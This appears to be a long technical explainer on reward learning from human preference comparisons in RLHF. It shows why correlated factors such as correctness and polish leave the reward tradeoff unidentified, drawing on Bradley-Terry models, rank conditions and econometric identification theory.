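# Why preference data with correlated factors cannot identify the intended reward, and why that is an alignment risk

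## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what it means to identify it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check. A test suite can show whether code runs, and an answer key can show whether a sum is right, but neither can show which of two explanations is clearer or which reply is kinder. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

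People first compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each answer a score, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, called the *policy*, to write answers that score highly. If the qualities people care about rise and fall together in the answers they compared, many scoring functions fit their judgements equally well. Those functions give different scores to answers in which one quality is high and another is low.

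### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard version of the procedure, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers, so that it followed instructions fairly well before the comparisons began. Labelers then saw different outputs for the same prompt and marked the one they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices and used its output as the reward in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

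The reward model is usually a language model too. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents a software framework for this kind of training, describes how developers build one. They take the fine-tuned model, remove the last layer (which turns its internal state into word probabilities), and train the rest to output a single number given a prompt and a response.

Labelers are shown two outputs at a time because people grade single outputs inconsistently, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The book also explains that a reward model stands in for the human because asking a person throughout the many rounds of training would be too expensive. Lambert adds that judging is much easier than writing, since a person can often pick the better of two poems without being able to compose either. Some interfaces record how strongly the labeler prefers one answer (an early Anthropic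 interface had an eight-point scale), but in practice almost everyone reduces the record to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

In the third step the policy does not chase the reward without limit. Developers normally maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model from which training started. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes it, controls how far the policy may drift. *OpenRLHF* gives the purpose of the penalty as limiting over-optimisation, in which a policy finds answers that the reward model scores higher than they deserve.

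Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model. For InstructGPT, however, most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the kind of answers the starting model tended to write, but was used to score answers from a policy that training was moving away from that model.

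### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. In the notation of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

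P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser. The quantity to minimise is

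L(r) = − Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with the sum running over all comparisons. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 choose the first. If the reward model puts the gap at 1, the average loss is 0.513. At a gap of 3 it is 0.649, because the model is now far too confident and pays heavily for the 20 people who chose otherwise. The minimum, 0.500, lies at a gap of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, which is exactly the gap at which the formula predicts 80%. With enough labels, then, the loss recovers the reward gap between two answers that people have compared.

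Learning from comparisons recovers only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. This is harmless, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt and a bonus they all share cannot change its choice.

Lambert gives several good reasons to doubt that people choose in this way: preferences drift during labeling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular when the answers are complex. But the problem of correlated factors arises even if every labeler chooses exactly as the formula prescribes, and it is easiest to see under that assumption.

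### Factors and tradeoffs

A single score has to summarize many properties of a response, among which Lambert names helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length. Each such property is a *factor*, and z is the list of a response's factor values. The simplest reward that combines them is a weighted sum, r = w·z, which for two factors means r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Reward learning has used this form since at least 2004, when Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied it to tasks such as driving, where the designer can name the things that matter but finds it hard to specify the trade-offs between them.

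With a linear reward, a comparison depends only on the *factor difference*, Δz = z(y) − z(y′), and the Bradley-Terry probability becomes σ(w·Δz).

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment on responses scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction following. They labelled pairs of responses by the reward ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction following. Under those weights, a response that is one point worse at following instructions must score three points higher on truthfulness to earn the same reward. It loses with a two-point lead in truthfulness, since 2 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = −¼, and wins with a four-point lead. The *tradeoff* between the two factors is therefore three, the ratio of the weights ¾ and ¼.

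Doubling both weights leaves the break-even lead at three, so the response with the two-point lead still loses. The only change is that 38% of labelers would choose against the better response, down from 44%. The overall size of the weights therefore determines how noisy the choices are, while their ratio determines which response is better. Size does affect the policy in the third step, but doubling the reward there has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway, and no value of β can correct a wrong ratio.

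Real rewards need not be linear. For example, the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story, so the value of an extra sentence depends on the task (adapted from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar). The tradeoff between two factors at any point is still the ratio of the rates at which the reward changes with each, but this ratio can vary from point to point. The linear case is still useful because the full difficulty already appears there.

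### Prediction, precision and identification

Imagine that in every labelled pair the response that is more truthful is also better at following instructions, and by the same number of points. Labelers then only ever see factor differences such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). Take three reward functions whose weights each add up to 1, and ask what share of people each one expects to prefer a given response:

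| Weights (truthfulness, instruction following) | Response one point better on both | Response one point more truthful, one point worse at instructions |
|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¾) | 73% | 38% |
| (¾, ¼) | 73% | 62% |
| (2, −1) | 73% | 95% |

The middle column describes the pairs in the data, on which the three rewards agree exactly. The right-hand column describes a *conflict pair*, in which one response is better on one factor and worse on the other. All three rewards disagree on this pair, and the last one penalizes instruction following.

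Developers usually judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts held-out comparisons, which are pairs kept back from training. Because these pairs come from the same pool as the training pairs, all three rewards in the table get the same score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a milder version of this in their experiment. When truthfulness and instruction following had a correlation of 0.9 in training, the reward model was right on 67.6% of fresh pairs from the same distribution, hardly worse than the 69.3% it reached when the two were uncorrelated. On pairs where the correlation was negative, its accuracy was 57.8%, against 64.5% for the model trained on uncorrelated data. Some of the loss evidently comes from these pairs being harder, since both models did worse on them, but the ordinary held-out test did not reveal the rest.

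*Precision* concerns how much an estimate would vary across samples of the same size. In the imagined data, the sum of the weights can be estimated precisely. Its standard error is about 0.023 with 10,000 pairs that differ by one point, and about 0.0023 with a million such pairs. But the extra data would not help to estimate the ratio of the weights, or to choose between (¼, ¾) and (2, −1), which both sum to 1.

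*Identification* concerns what we could learn from unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made the idea precise in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) by supposing that we already know the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample reveals, and asking what we can infer about the quantities behind them. More data cannot resolve anything still undetermined. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state the modern definition. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, and a function of the parameters is identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent parameter values. In the example, the sum of the weights is identifiable, but the tradeoff is not, because it equals 3 for the first row of the table, ⅓ for the second and −½ for the third.

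The *identified set* consists of all the reward functions that would predict the available comparisons equally well even with unlimited data. In the example it is the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1. (For any number of factors, whether the set shrinks to a point depends on how many independent directions the factor differences span.)

Preference data can be sufficient without singling out one reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) what one wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data suffice if every reward that gives the same f as the true one also gives the same g. Uncertainty about a bonus that depends only on the prompt is therefore harmless, because the bonus changes neither the comparisons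 between responses to that prompt nor the best policy. Uncertainty about how the reward is split between truthfulness and instruction following matters as soon as the policy has to choose between the two.

None of the three properties is a reliable sign of the others. A reward model may predict very well while the tradeoff is unidentified, as in the table. A tradeoff may also be identified but badly estimated, and Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) warn in *Partial Identification* that identification does not guarantee good performance in finite samples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar classify their own result as an estimation problem of this kind, since a correlation of 0.9 leaves some conflict pairs in the data, so unlimited data would determine the weights.

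### Where the idea comes from

Economists encountered the problem of correlated factors before they had terms for it. Frisch (1934), in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems*, considered three variables that obey two linear relations at once, so that every observation falls on a line, and pointed out that points on a line cannot determine a plane. He also saw that errors in the data make this failure easy to miss. Exact data would give each coefficient as zero divided by zero, so the failure would be obvious. Real data contain small errors, so the calculation divides one error by another and returns a definite but meaningless number. Frisch called this "fictitious determinateness" and believed that it had made a substantial part of the regression work on economic data in his day meaningless. For decades afterwards, researchers treated identification as a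 yes-or-no matter and added assumptions until the answer was yes. From the 1990s on, Charles Manski and others developed the alternative of reporting all the values consistent with the data and credible assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, stresses that problems of this kind call for better data, since more data of the same kind cannot resolve them. Assuming that the two weights are equal would shrink the line of possible weights in the example to a point, but the conclusion would be only as believable as that assumption. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for identification in the literature that has since developed.

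Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, faces the same obstacle. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell named the key issue "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from the set, preferring those that most clearly separate the expert's policy from worse ones. Comparisons are more informative, because a reward of zero everywhere implies an even split on every pair, and one lopsided vote count rules it out. How much more they reveal depends on which pairs people compare. Similarly, Manski (2006)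 notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that a consumer's choice shows that the chosen option is at least as good as the others on offer, but not how the others rank.

RLHF needs a single reward function to optimise, even when the data are consistent with several, whereas an econometrician could report the whole set. We therefore need to know when the comparisons people label determine the tradeoffs they care about. When they don't, we need to know which reward function training selects and how much intended reward a policy loses by optimising it.

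## What comparisons identify when every pair can be compared

When every labelled pair differed equally on truthfulness and instruction following, the weights could lie anywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Adding one kind of pair in which the two factors conflict is enough to determine the weights. Suppose people also compare two responses, one of which is one point more truthful but one point worse at following instructions, and 38% prefer the more truthful one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.38/0.62), or about −½, so w₁ − w₂ = −½. The only weights that satisfy both equations are ¼ for truthfulness and ¾ for instruction following.

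The same method works without naming any factors. For each prompt, any response can serve as the reference, and many people compare every other response with it. If a response's vote share against the reference is p, the reward gap between them is ln(p/(1 − p)). The only remaining unknown is the reference response's reward, which can be a different number for every prompt. This unknown is the bonus that depends only on the prompt, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats in a formal proposition.

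The formula for the usual policy shows why the bonus is harmless. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A bonus c(x) multiplies every term by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for distributions of this form, only a constant shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. Complete comparisons therefore identify the reward except for this shift, which does not affect the policy.

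Other uses require the absolute level of the reward. A person may prefer one of two answers to a medical question even though both are dangerous. A developer who wants the system to decline whenever its best answer scores below some threshold needs to know that level, and no number of comparisons between answers to the same question can supply it.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Under the condition that Skalse and colleagues give for sufficient data, ambiguity is harmless exactly when any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish serve the intended use equally well. In mathematical terms, the partition of reward functions by the data refines the partition by the use, meaning that every group of functions the data cannot distinguish lies wholly inside a group of functions that serve the use equally well.

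Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt, and three candidate rewards:

| Reward of A, B, C | Share preferring B to A | Share preferring C to B | Best response | Responses scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | C | none |
| 5, 6, 8 | 73% | 88% | C | all |
| 0, 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | C | none |

The votes distinguish the bottom reward from the top two, but do not distinguish the top two from each other. This ambiguity does no harm when picking the best response, because all three rewards select the same one. However, the top two give opposite results when the threshold is applied, and we cannot tell from the votes which result is right.

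Once a processing step discards a distinction between rewards, no later step can recover it from the output. If a developer keeps only the majority winner of each comparison, the top and bottom rewards in the table also become indistinguishable. Combining two data sources helps when each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

### Rewards earned step by step

So far each response has earned a single reward. In driving or in a game, an agent earns reward as it goes along, and Skalse and colleagues work in this more general setting. An agent in state s takes action a, lands in state s′ and earns R(s, a, s′). The return G of a sequence of steps is the sum of these rewards, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A noisy labeler chooses between sequences ζ₁ and ζ₂ according to

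P(ζ₁ preferred to ζ₂) = σ(b · (G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂)))

which is the Bradley-Terry model with returns in place of single rewards. The number b, which the analysis takes as given, sets how consistently people pick the better sequence.

Suppose that people compare all possible trajectory fragments, meaning all finite runs of steps that the environment allows. Their vote shares then fix the reward of every possible step, and only the rewards of impossible steps remain free (Theorem 3.8). The proof takes one line. A fragment with no steps in it has a return of zero, so if a share p of people prefer a single step to no step at all, then

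R(s, a, s′) = (1/b) · ln(p/(1 − p))

The comparisons determine even the additive constant, because the empty fragment supplies a zero point. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of this result to the flexibility of the permitted comparisons, but it is hard to picture a labeler comparing a driving manoeuvre with nothing happening.

More realistically, people compare complete trajectories that begin in a starting state. Two things then stay undetermined (Theorem 3.9). One is the reward of steps that no trajectory from a starting state ever reaches. The other is *potential shaping*, which replaces R by

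R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Whatever Φ adds on arrival in a state, it takes away on departure, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the term for the starting state. If Φ has the same value in all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount and every vote share stays put. Ignoring discounting, for example, a reward of 3 for a finished essay gives the same total as a reward of 2 for reaching the outline and 1 for finishing from there. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless too.

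This result is related to the fact that, in RLHF, any function of the prompt can be added to the reward without changing the comparisons. The prompt is the starting state s₀, and people only compare responses to the same prompt, so Φ(s₀) can differ between prompts without affecting any comparison.

### Why noise carries information about size

Under these models, labelers who never make mistakes are less informative than noisy ones. A perfectly consistent labeler picks the better response every time, whether the reward gap is 1 or 3. A noisy labeler picks it 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so the gap can be estimated from how often the labeler picks the better response.

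Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns (Theorem 3.10). Multiplying the reward by a positive number always preserves that order, and in some environments no other change does. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once gives the same return as taking the first twice, so a labeler's indifference between these options fixes the ratio of the rewards. In other environments, any change that keeps the step rewards in order and keeps zero at zero leaves every comparison the same.

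When outcomes are uncertain, knowing how a labeler ranks them is not always enough to identify the best policy. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that the usual model of summed rewards can fail to identify the best policy in three situations, including when labels are noiseless. In their example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth ½ on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −½ and the agent should take the safe action. A noiseless labeler ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels are identical even though the best actions are opposite.

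Noise would distinguish the two prizes, but doing so would take many labels. With b = 1, a labeler would mistakenly prefer safety to the win 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and 123 times in a million if it were 9. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the share choosing the win would be 75% or 71%, and a couple of thousand labels would be enough to detect the difference. Noise is useful for measuring the gaps between rewards only when they are small enough for people to get some comparisons wrong.

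Knox and colleagues also describe a case in which nothing is uncertain but labelers see only single steps. For example, suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −1, or take a longer route of two steps with a reward of −0.4 each. The longer route is better, but if the reward for each of its steps were −0.6, leaving at once would be better. A noiseless labeler prefers either step of the longer route to the immediate exit in both versions, so the labels are again the same.

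Inferring the sizes of reward gaps from noisy choices also requires knowing the noise's distribution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the Bradley-Terry model, whose noise is fixed in advance, with a model that learns both the mean reward of a response and how much people's valuations of it vary. With fixed noise, preferences identify the reward up to an additive constant. In the more flexible model, they don't identify its scale either, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged. Losing the scale matters little, since β can compensate for it. Assuming the wrong shape for the noise is worse, because it distorts the ratios between reward gaps. For example, vote shares of 73% and 95% imply that the second gap is three times the first if the noise is logistic, but only about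 2.7 times if it is normal.

### Taking the reward to a new environment

In a fixed environment, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories are enough to compute an optimal policy, but the learned reward can fail when the developer uses it in a different environment. For example, suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function pays 2 for either outcome, and another pays 10 for the first and −6 for the second. Both average 2, so an expert who maximises expected reward behaves the same way under both. In a new environment where the first outcome has a 90% chance, the action is worth 2 under the first function and 8.4 under the second.

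Skalse and colleagues show that this can be arbitrarily bad (Theorem 4.2). For any true reward and any choice of values for the actions in the new environment, some reward function has the same expected step rewards as the true one in the old environment and yields the chosen values in the new one wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. This is because each environment imposes one linear equation on the rewards of an action's outcomes, and some set of rewards always satisfies both equations when the two probability distributions differ.

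The theorem applies to any data that depend only on the expected value of actions, which includes standard models of expert demonstrations. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments, because labelers see which outcome occurred and can compare the 10 with the −6 directly. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the successor state s′. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, both outcomes must earn the same and the construction fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Ng and Russell, and later Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, restricted rewards in this way, which hid the additional ambiguity. The theorem has no consequences for a language model extending its own text, because the chosen word determines the next state. It could matter for an agent whose users or tools respond unpredictably.

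Comparisons cover only states reached in the old environment. If the new environment contains other states, the learned reward for them mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to favor some functions over others.

### Comparing segments of equal length

The other two failures that Knox and colleagues describe arise even when labels are noisy. Knox and colleagues assume that every possible pair of segments of one fixed length appears infinitely often in the data, which excludes comparisons between segments of different lengths.

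If an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, its best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward of every step makes it gain 1 point per step instead, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Yet preference probabilities between segments of equal length stay the same, because both segments gain the same amount. This problem affects any task whose episodes can vary in length. Knox and colleagues saw a dramatic case in their own experiments, and suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often make all episodes the same length. This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, which lets people compare one step with two, or with none, and those comparisons reveal the added constant.

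Comparisons between single steps don't identify the discount factor γ either, because they involve no discounting. Yet γ can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. Waiting is worth 2.43 points if γ is 0.9 but only 0.75 if γ is 0.5. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that γ is known. Language-model developers have mostly compared single steps, counting a whole response as one step. If the episode ends after that response, neither the constant nor γ affects the policy. Both would matter if a developer used the same reward to plan over a long conversation.

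Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its summed reward. When every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their model predicts a preference for the steps towards the goal. It identifies the set of optimal policies from equal-length comparisons, with or without noise, and it predicted people's choices better in a simulated delivery task. However, it assumes that labelers can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful where they lack expertise.

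### How many pairs people would have to compare

All the favourable results assume that people compare every relevant pair often enough for the vote shares to be known exactly. Nobody can do this for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

Identifying the rewards does not require comparing every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed list of items, the Bradley-Terry model recovers all the rewards up to a constant if a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. But in RLHF a response typically appears in the data only once, so there are few such chains. The reward model therefore has to generalize between responses through the features they share, and it can meaningfully compare only items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

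If the features are known and the reward is linear in them, far fewer pairs are needed. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites the usual condition that the feature differences in the comparisons span the whole feature space. Two factors can therefore need as few as two kinds of pair, as in the example of truthfulness and instruction following. The paper also studies labelers who have several objectives and may declare two options incomparable. Under a richer version of the same condition, their labels identify the sum of the objectives but not the individual objectives, which can be mixed together in infinitely many ways when there are three or more. This does not harm a policy that maximises the sum, but such a policy does worse if the responses people compare never differ in some direction that the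 policy can move in.

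## When factors move together exactly

A few lines of algebra show why the factor differences have to span the whole factor space, and what stays unknown when they don't.

### The rank condition

Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the weights w predict that a share σ(w·Δz) of people will prefer the first response in a pair. Now take a second weight vector, v, that predicts the same share:

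σ(w·Δz) = σ(v·Δz)

The function σ keeps rising as its input rises, so it never gives the same value for two different inputs. The inputs must therefore be equal, which means that

(w − v)·Δz = 0

Geometrically, w − v is *orthogonal* (at right angles) to Δz. Every step also works in reverse, so two weight vectors predict all the comparisons equally well if and only if their difference is orthogonal to every factor difference in the data.

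The *span* of the factor differences is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. If the span is smaller than the whole factor space, some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to every factor difference, so w + tu fits exactly as well as w for any number t. If the span is the whole space and some v fits as well as w, then w − v is orthogonal to every vector in the space, including itself. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to itself, so v = w.

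Bower and Balzano (2020) state in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that, for items with k known features, the weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span ℝᵏ, the space of all lists of k real numbers. Equivalently, the matrix with these differences as its rows must have rank k.

They also prove a version that a developer can compute once the factors have been measured. Let Σ be the average of the matrix ΔzΔzᵀ over all pairs. For any direction u of length one, uᵀΣu is the average of (u·Δz)², which is zero only if no pair differs in that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is the lowest value this average can take, so the weights are identifiable if and only if that eigenvalue is positive. If every pair differs by (1, 1), all four entries of Σ are 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to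 the direction (1, −1), in which one factor rises and the other falls. Strong but imperfect correlation would make the smallest eigenvalue small but positive.

So identifying k weights requires at least k different pairs, however many people label each one. Bower and Balzano trained a model of how people judge the shape of legislative districts on 5,150 comparisons, but these covered only 94 distinct pairs. That could be enough for the 27 features they used, but not for 100.

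When the condition fails, the labels can still determine some combinations of the weights. A weighted sum a·w has the same value for every weight vector w that fits the labels exactly when a lies in the span. For example, if length varies freely while two other factors move together, the labels determine the weight on length and the sum of the other two weights, but not how that sum divides between them.

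### An example with correctness and polish

Suppose that whenever one response in a training pair is more correct than the other by some amount d, it is also more polished by d. The amount may vary from pair to pair. The true weights are (2, 0), so people care about correctness and not at all about polish. Here are four weight vectors and the share of people each one expects to prefer the first response:

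| Weights (correctness, polish) | Training pair, difference (d, d) | Difference (−1, +2) | Difference (+1, +4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | σ(2d) | 12% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | σ(2d) | 73% | 99% |
| (0, 2) | σ(2d) | 98% | over 99.9% |
| (3, −1) | σ(2d) | 0.7% | 27% |

All four sets of weights give the same predictions on every training pair, because the two weights in each set add up to 2. In the third column, the first response is one point less correct but two points more polished. Only 12% of people would choose it, but a reward model with weights (1, 1) predicts that 73% would and scores it above the more correct response. The error is even larger with weights (0, 2).

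The weights (3, −1) rank the pair in the third column correctly, although they exaggerate how lopsided the vote would be. They rank the pair in the last column incorrectly. The first response there is better on correctness and much better on polish, and the true reward scores it 2 points higher, but under (3, −1) the penalty on polish outweighs the gain in correctness. So rewards that fit the data can rank a pair differently even when one response is better on both factors, if its lead is larger on one factor than on the other.

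Every weight vector that fits has the form (2 − t, t) for some number t. If correctness differs by Δc and polish by Δp, the reward gap is

2Δc + t(Δp − Δc)

When Δp equals Δc, the second term vanishes and t has no effect. On any other pair, we can choose t to give any reward gap, so a reward that fits the data perfectly can predict any share strictly between 0% and 100%. Even if we assume neither weight is negative, the prediction for the pair in the third column can range from 12% to 98%.

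### Correlations can hide the problem

The correlation between correctness and polish across all the responses in a dataset can badly mislead a developer checking for this problem. For example, two responses to one prompt might score (1, 5) and (2, 6) for correctness and polish, while two responses to another score (5, 1) and (6, 2). The correlation across the four responses is −0.88, so the factors seem to conflict often. But people compare only responses to the same prompt, and in each pair one response scores exactly one point higher on both factors.

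*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an even smaller example. Two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) together span the plane, but their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them reveals nothing about how the first feature affects the reward.

Checking the factors two at a time is not enough either, even if the developer uses differences within each pair of responses. Suppose that the differences in length and detail vary independently and by similar amounts, and that the difference in warmth always equals their sum. Warmth then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. None of these correlations looks alarming, yet adding 1 to the weights on length and detail and subtracting 1 from the weight on warmth changes no prediction. The developer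 can detect this by checking the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which depends on all the factors at once and is zero here.

### More labels and a lower loss

In the correctness and polish example, the four weight vectors have the same loss however people label the training pairs. The loss depends on the weights only through w·Δz, so the losses are equal on every sample, not just on average.

A reward with a lower loss can even have a worse tradeoff. When all pairs differ by one point, the lowest average loss that any reward can reach with unlimited data is 0.365, and all four weight vectors reach it. The weights (1.8, 0) correctly give polish no value, but their loss is higher, at 0.368. A developer who picked the reward with the lowest loss would therefore prefer (0, 2), which values only polish, to (1.8, 0). Reducing the loss brings the sum of the weights closer to 2 but does not determine how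 that sum is divided between the factors.

Collecting more labels has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, but they measure the error as

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w))

where ŵ is the estimate and w the truth. This is a *semi-norm*, a measure of length that can be zero for a vector that isn't zero. In the example, it puts (2, 0) and (0, 2) at a distance of zero from each other. The theorem is correct, but it promises nothing about the tradeoff between correctness and polish.

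A prior over the weights doesn't solve this problem. Someone who starts out thinking (2, 0) is three times as likely as (0, 2) will still think so after a million labels, because both predict every label equally well.

Even if people reported the exact reward gap in every pair instead of just making a choice, a developer would learn only that the weights add up to 2. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, study a similar difficulty in a consumer who learns her own tastes. A seller offers her bundles of goods, and she observes each bundle's utility with some noise. The seller can stop her learning while still selling to her by choosing bundles orthogonal to the error in her current estimates. Suppose the first of two goods is worth 2 to her and the second is worth 0, but she believes the reverse. A bundle with one of each gives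 her 2 units of utility on average, as she expected, so she has no reason to change her mind. The paper's main analysis assumes that her earlier purchases varied in every direction, so she already has some information about each good. A reward model trained only on pairs in which the factors move together never gets such information about each factor.

### What labelers notice

So far we have assumed that people take every factor into account. Bower and Balzano argue that people often compare two things using only the few features that stand out. In their example, a study of legislative districts, everyone judged district A more compact than district B, and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C. No fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce those numbers. On six of seven test sets, the standard linear model ranked districts less well than a model in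 which people use only the features that differ most.

In that model, the features that a person ignores count as zero in the difference, and the rank condition applies to the result. Suppose people judged some of the correctness-and-polish pairs on correctness alone and others on polish alone. The differences would then be (d, 0) and (0, d), which span the plane, so the same pairs that could not identify the weights before would now identify them. But if people notice only the largest difference in each pair, a factor whose difference is never the largest never affects a choice, and its weight stays unknown even if the factor varies independently of the others.

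To benefit from this, a developer would have to know which features people used in each comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines what happens without that knowledge, when people may pay varying attention to the reward and lean by default towards one response in a pair. Any reward function can then explain the votes, given suitable defaults. For example, 73% of people might choose a response because its reward is 1 point higher, or because they ignore the reward and habitually pick responses of that kind. The paper concludes that neither a prior, nor a larger reward model, nor more labels of the same kind can separate these explanations on their own.

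### When the missing direction does no harm

A failure of the rank condition is sometimes harmless, as when the data cannot determine a constant added to all rewards. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a case of the same rule. If every response has its own factor, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, the weights are the rewards. Each factor difference contains one +1 and one −1, so it is orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all rewards rise equally. If chains of comparisons connect all the responses, this is the only free direction. Zhu and colleagues remove it by requiring the weights to add up to zero. That requirement would not help with correctness and polish, because the free direction there is (1, −1), whose entries already add up to zero.

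Redundant factors are also harmless when they are redundant by definition. For example, the number of correct claims in a response plus the number of incorrect claims always equals the total number of claims. Preference data cannot identify the weights of a reward that includes all three counts, but no policy can write a response that breaks the equation, so every reward that fits the data ranks all possible responses the same way.

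Sometimes people don't care about the missing direction. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) model a user who prefers items close to an ideal combination of features, where distance can have more weight in some directions than in others. If distance in a direction has no weight, the data can't identify where the ideal lies in that direction. They point out that the unidentifiable part also plays little role in the user's preferences, and their measure of accuracy ignores it.

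Correctness and polish move together only because of how the training responses happened to be written. The definitions of the two factors allow a policy to write a polished answer that is wrong. People also care about the direction missing from the data, since they would lose 2 units of reward if a response gave up one point of correctness for one point of polish.

In one borderline case, which *ResponseRank* considers, people compare responses only within a domain. If poems are compared only with other poems, being a poem never differs within a pair, so the data cannot identify its weight. This does no harm if the prompt always settles whether the response should be a poem, but it matters if the policy can answer an ordinary question in verse. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this kind of ambiguity the primary obstacle to using learned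 rewards for purposes beyond imitation and reward design, because the recovered reward may differ from the intended one and fail in use.

### Rewards that are not linear

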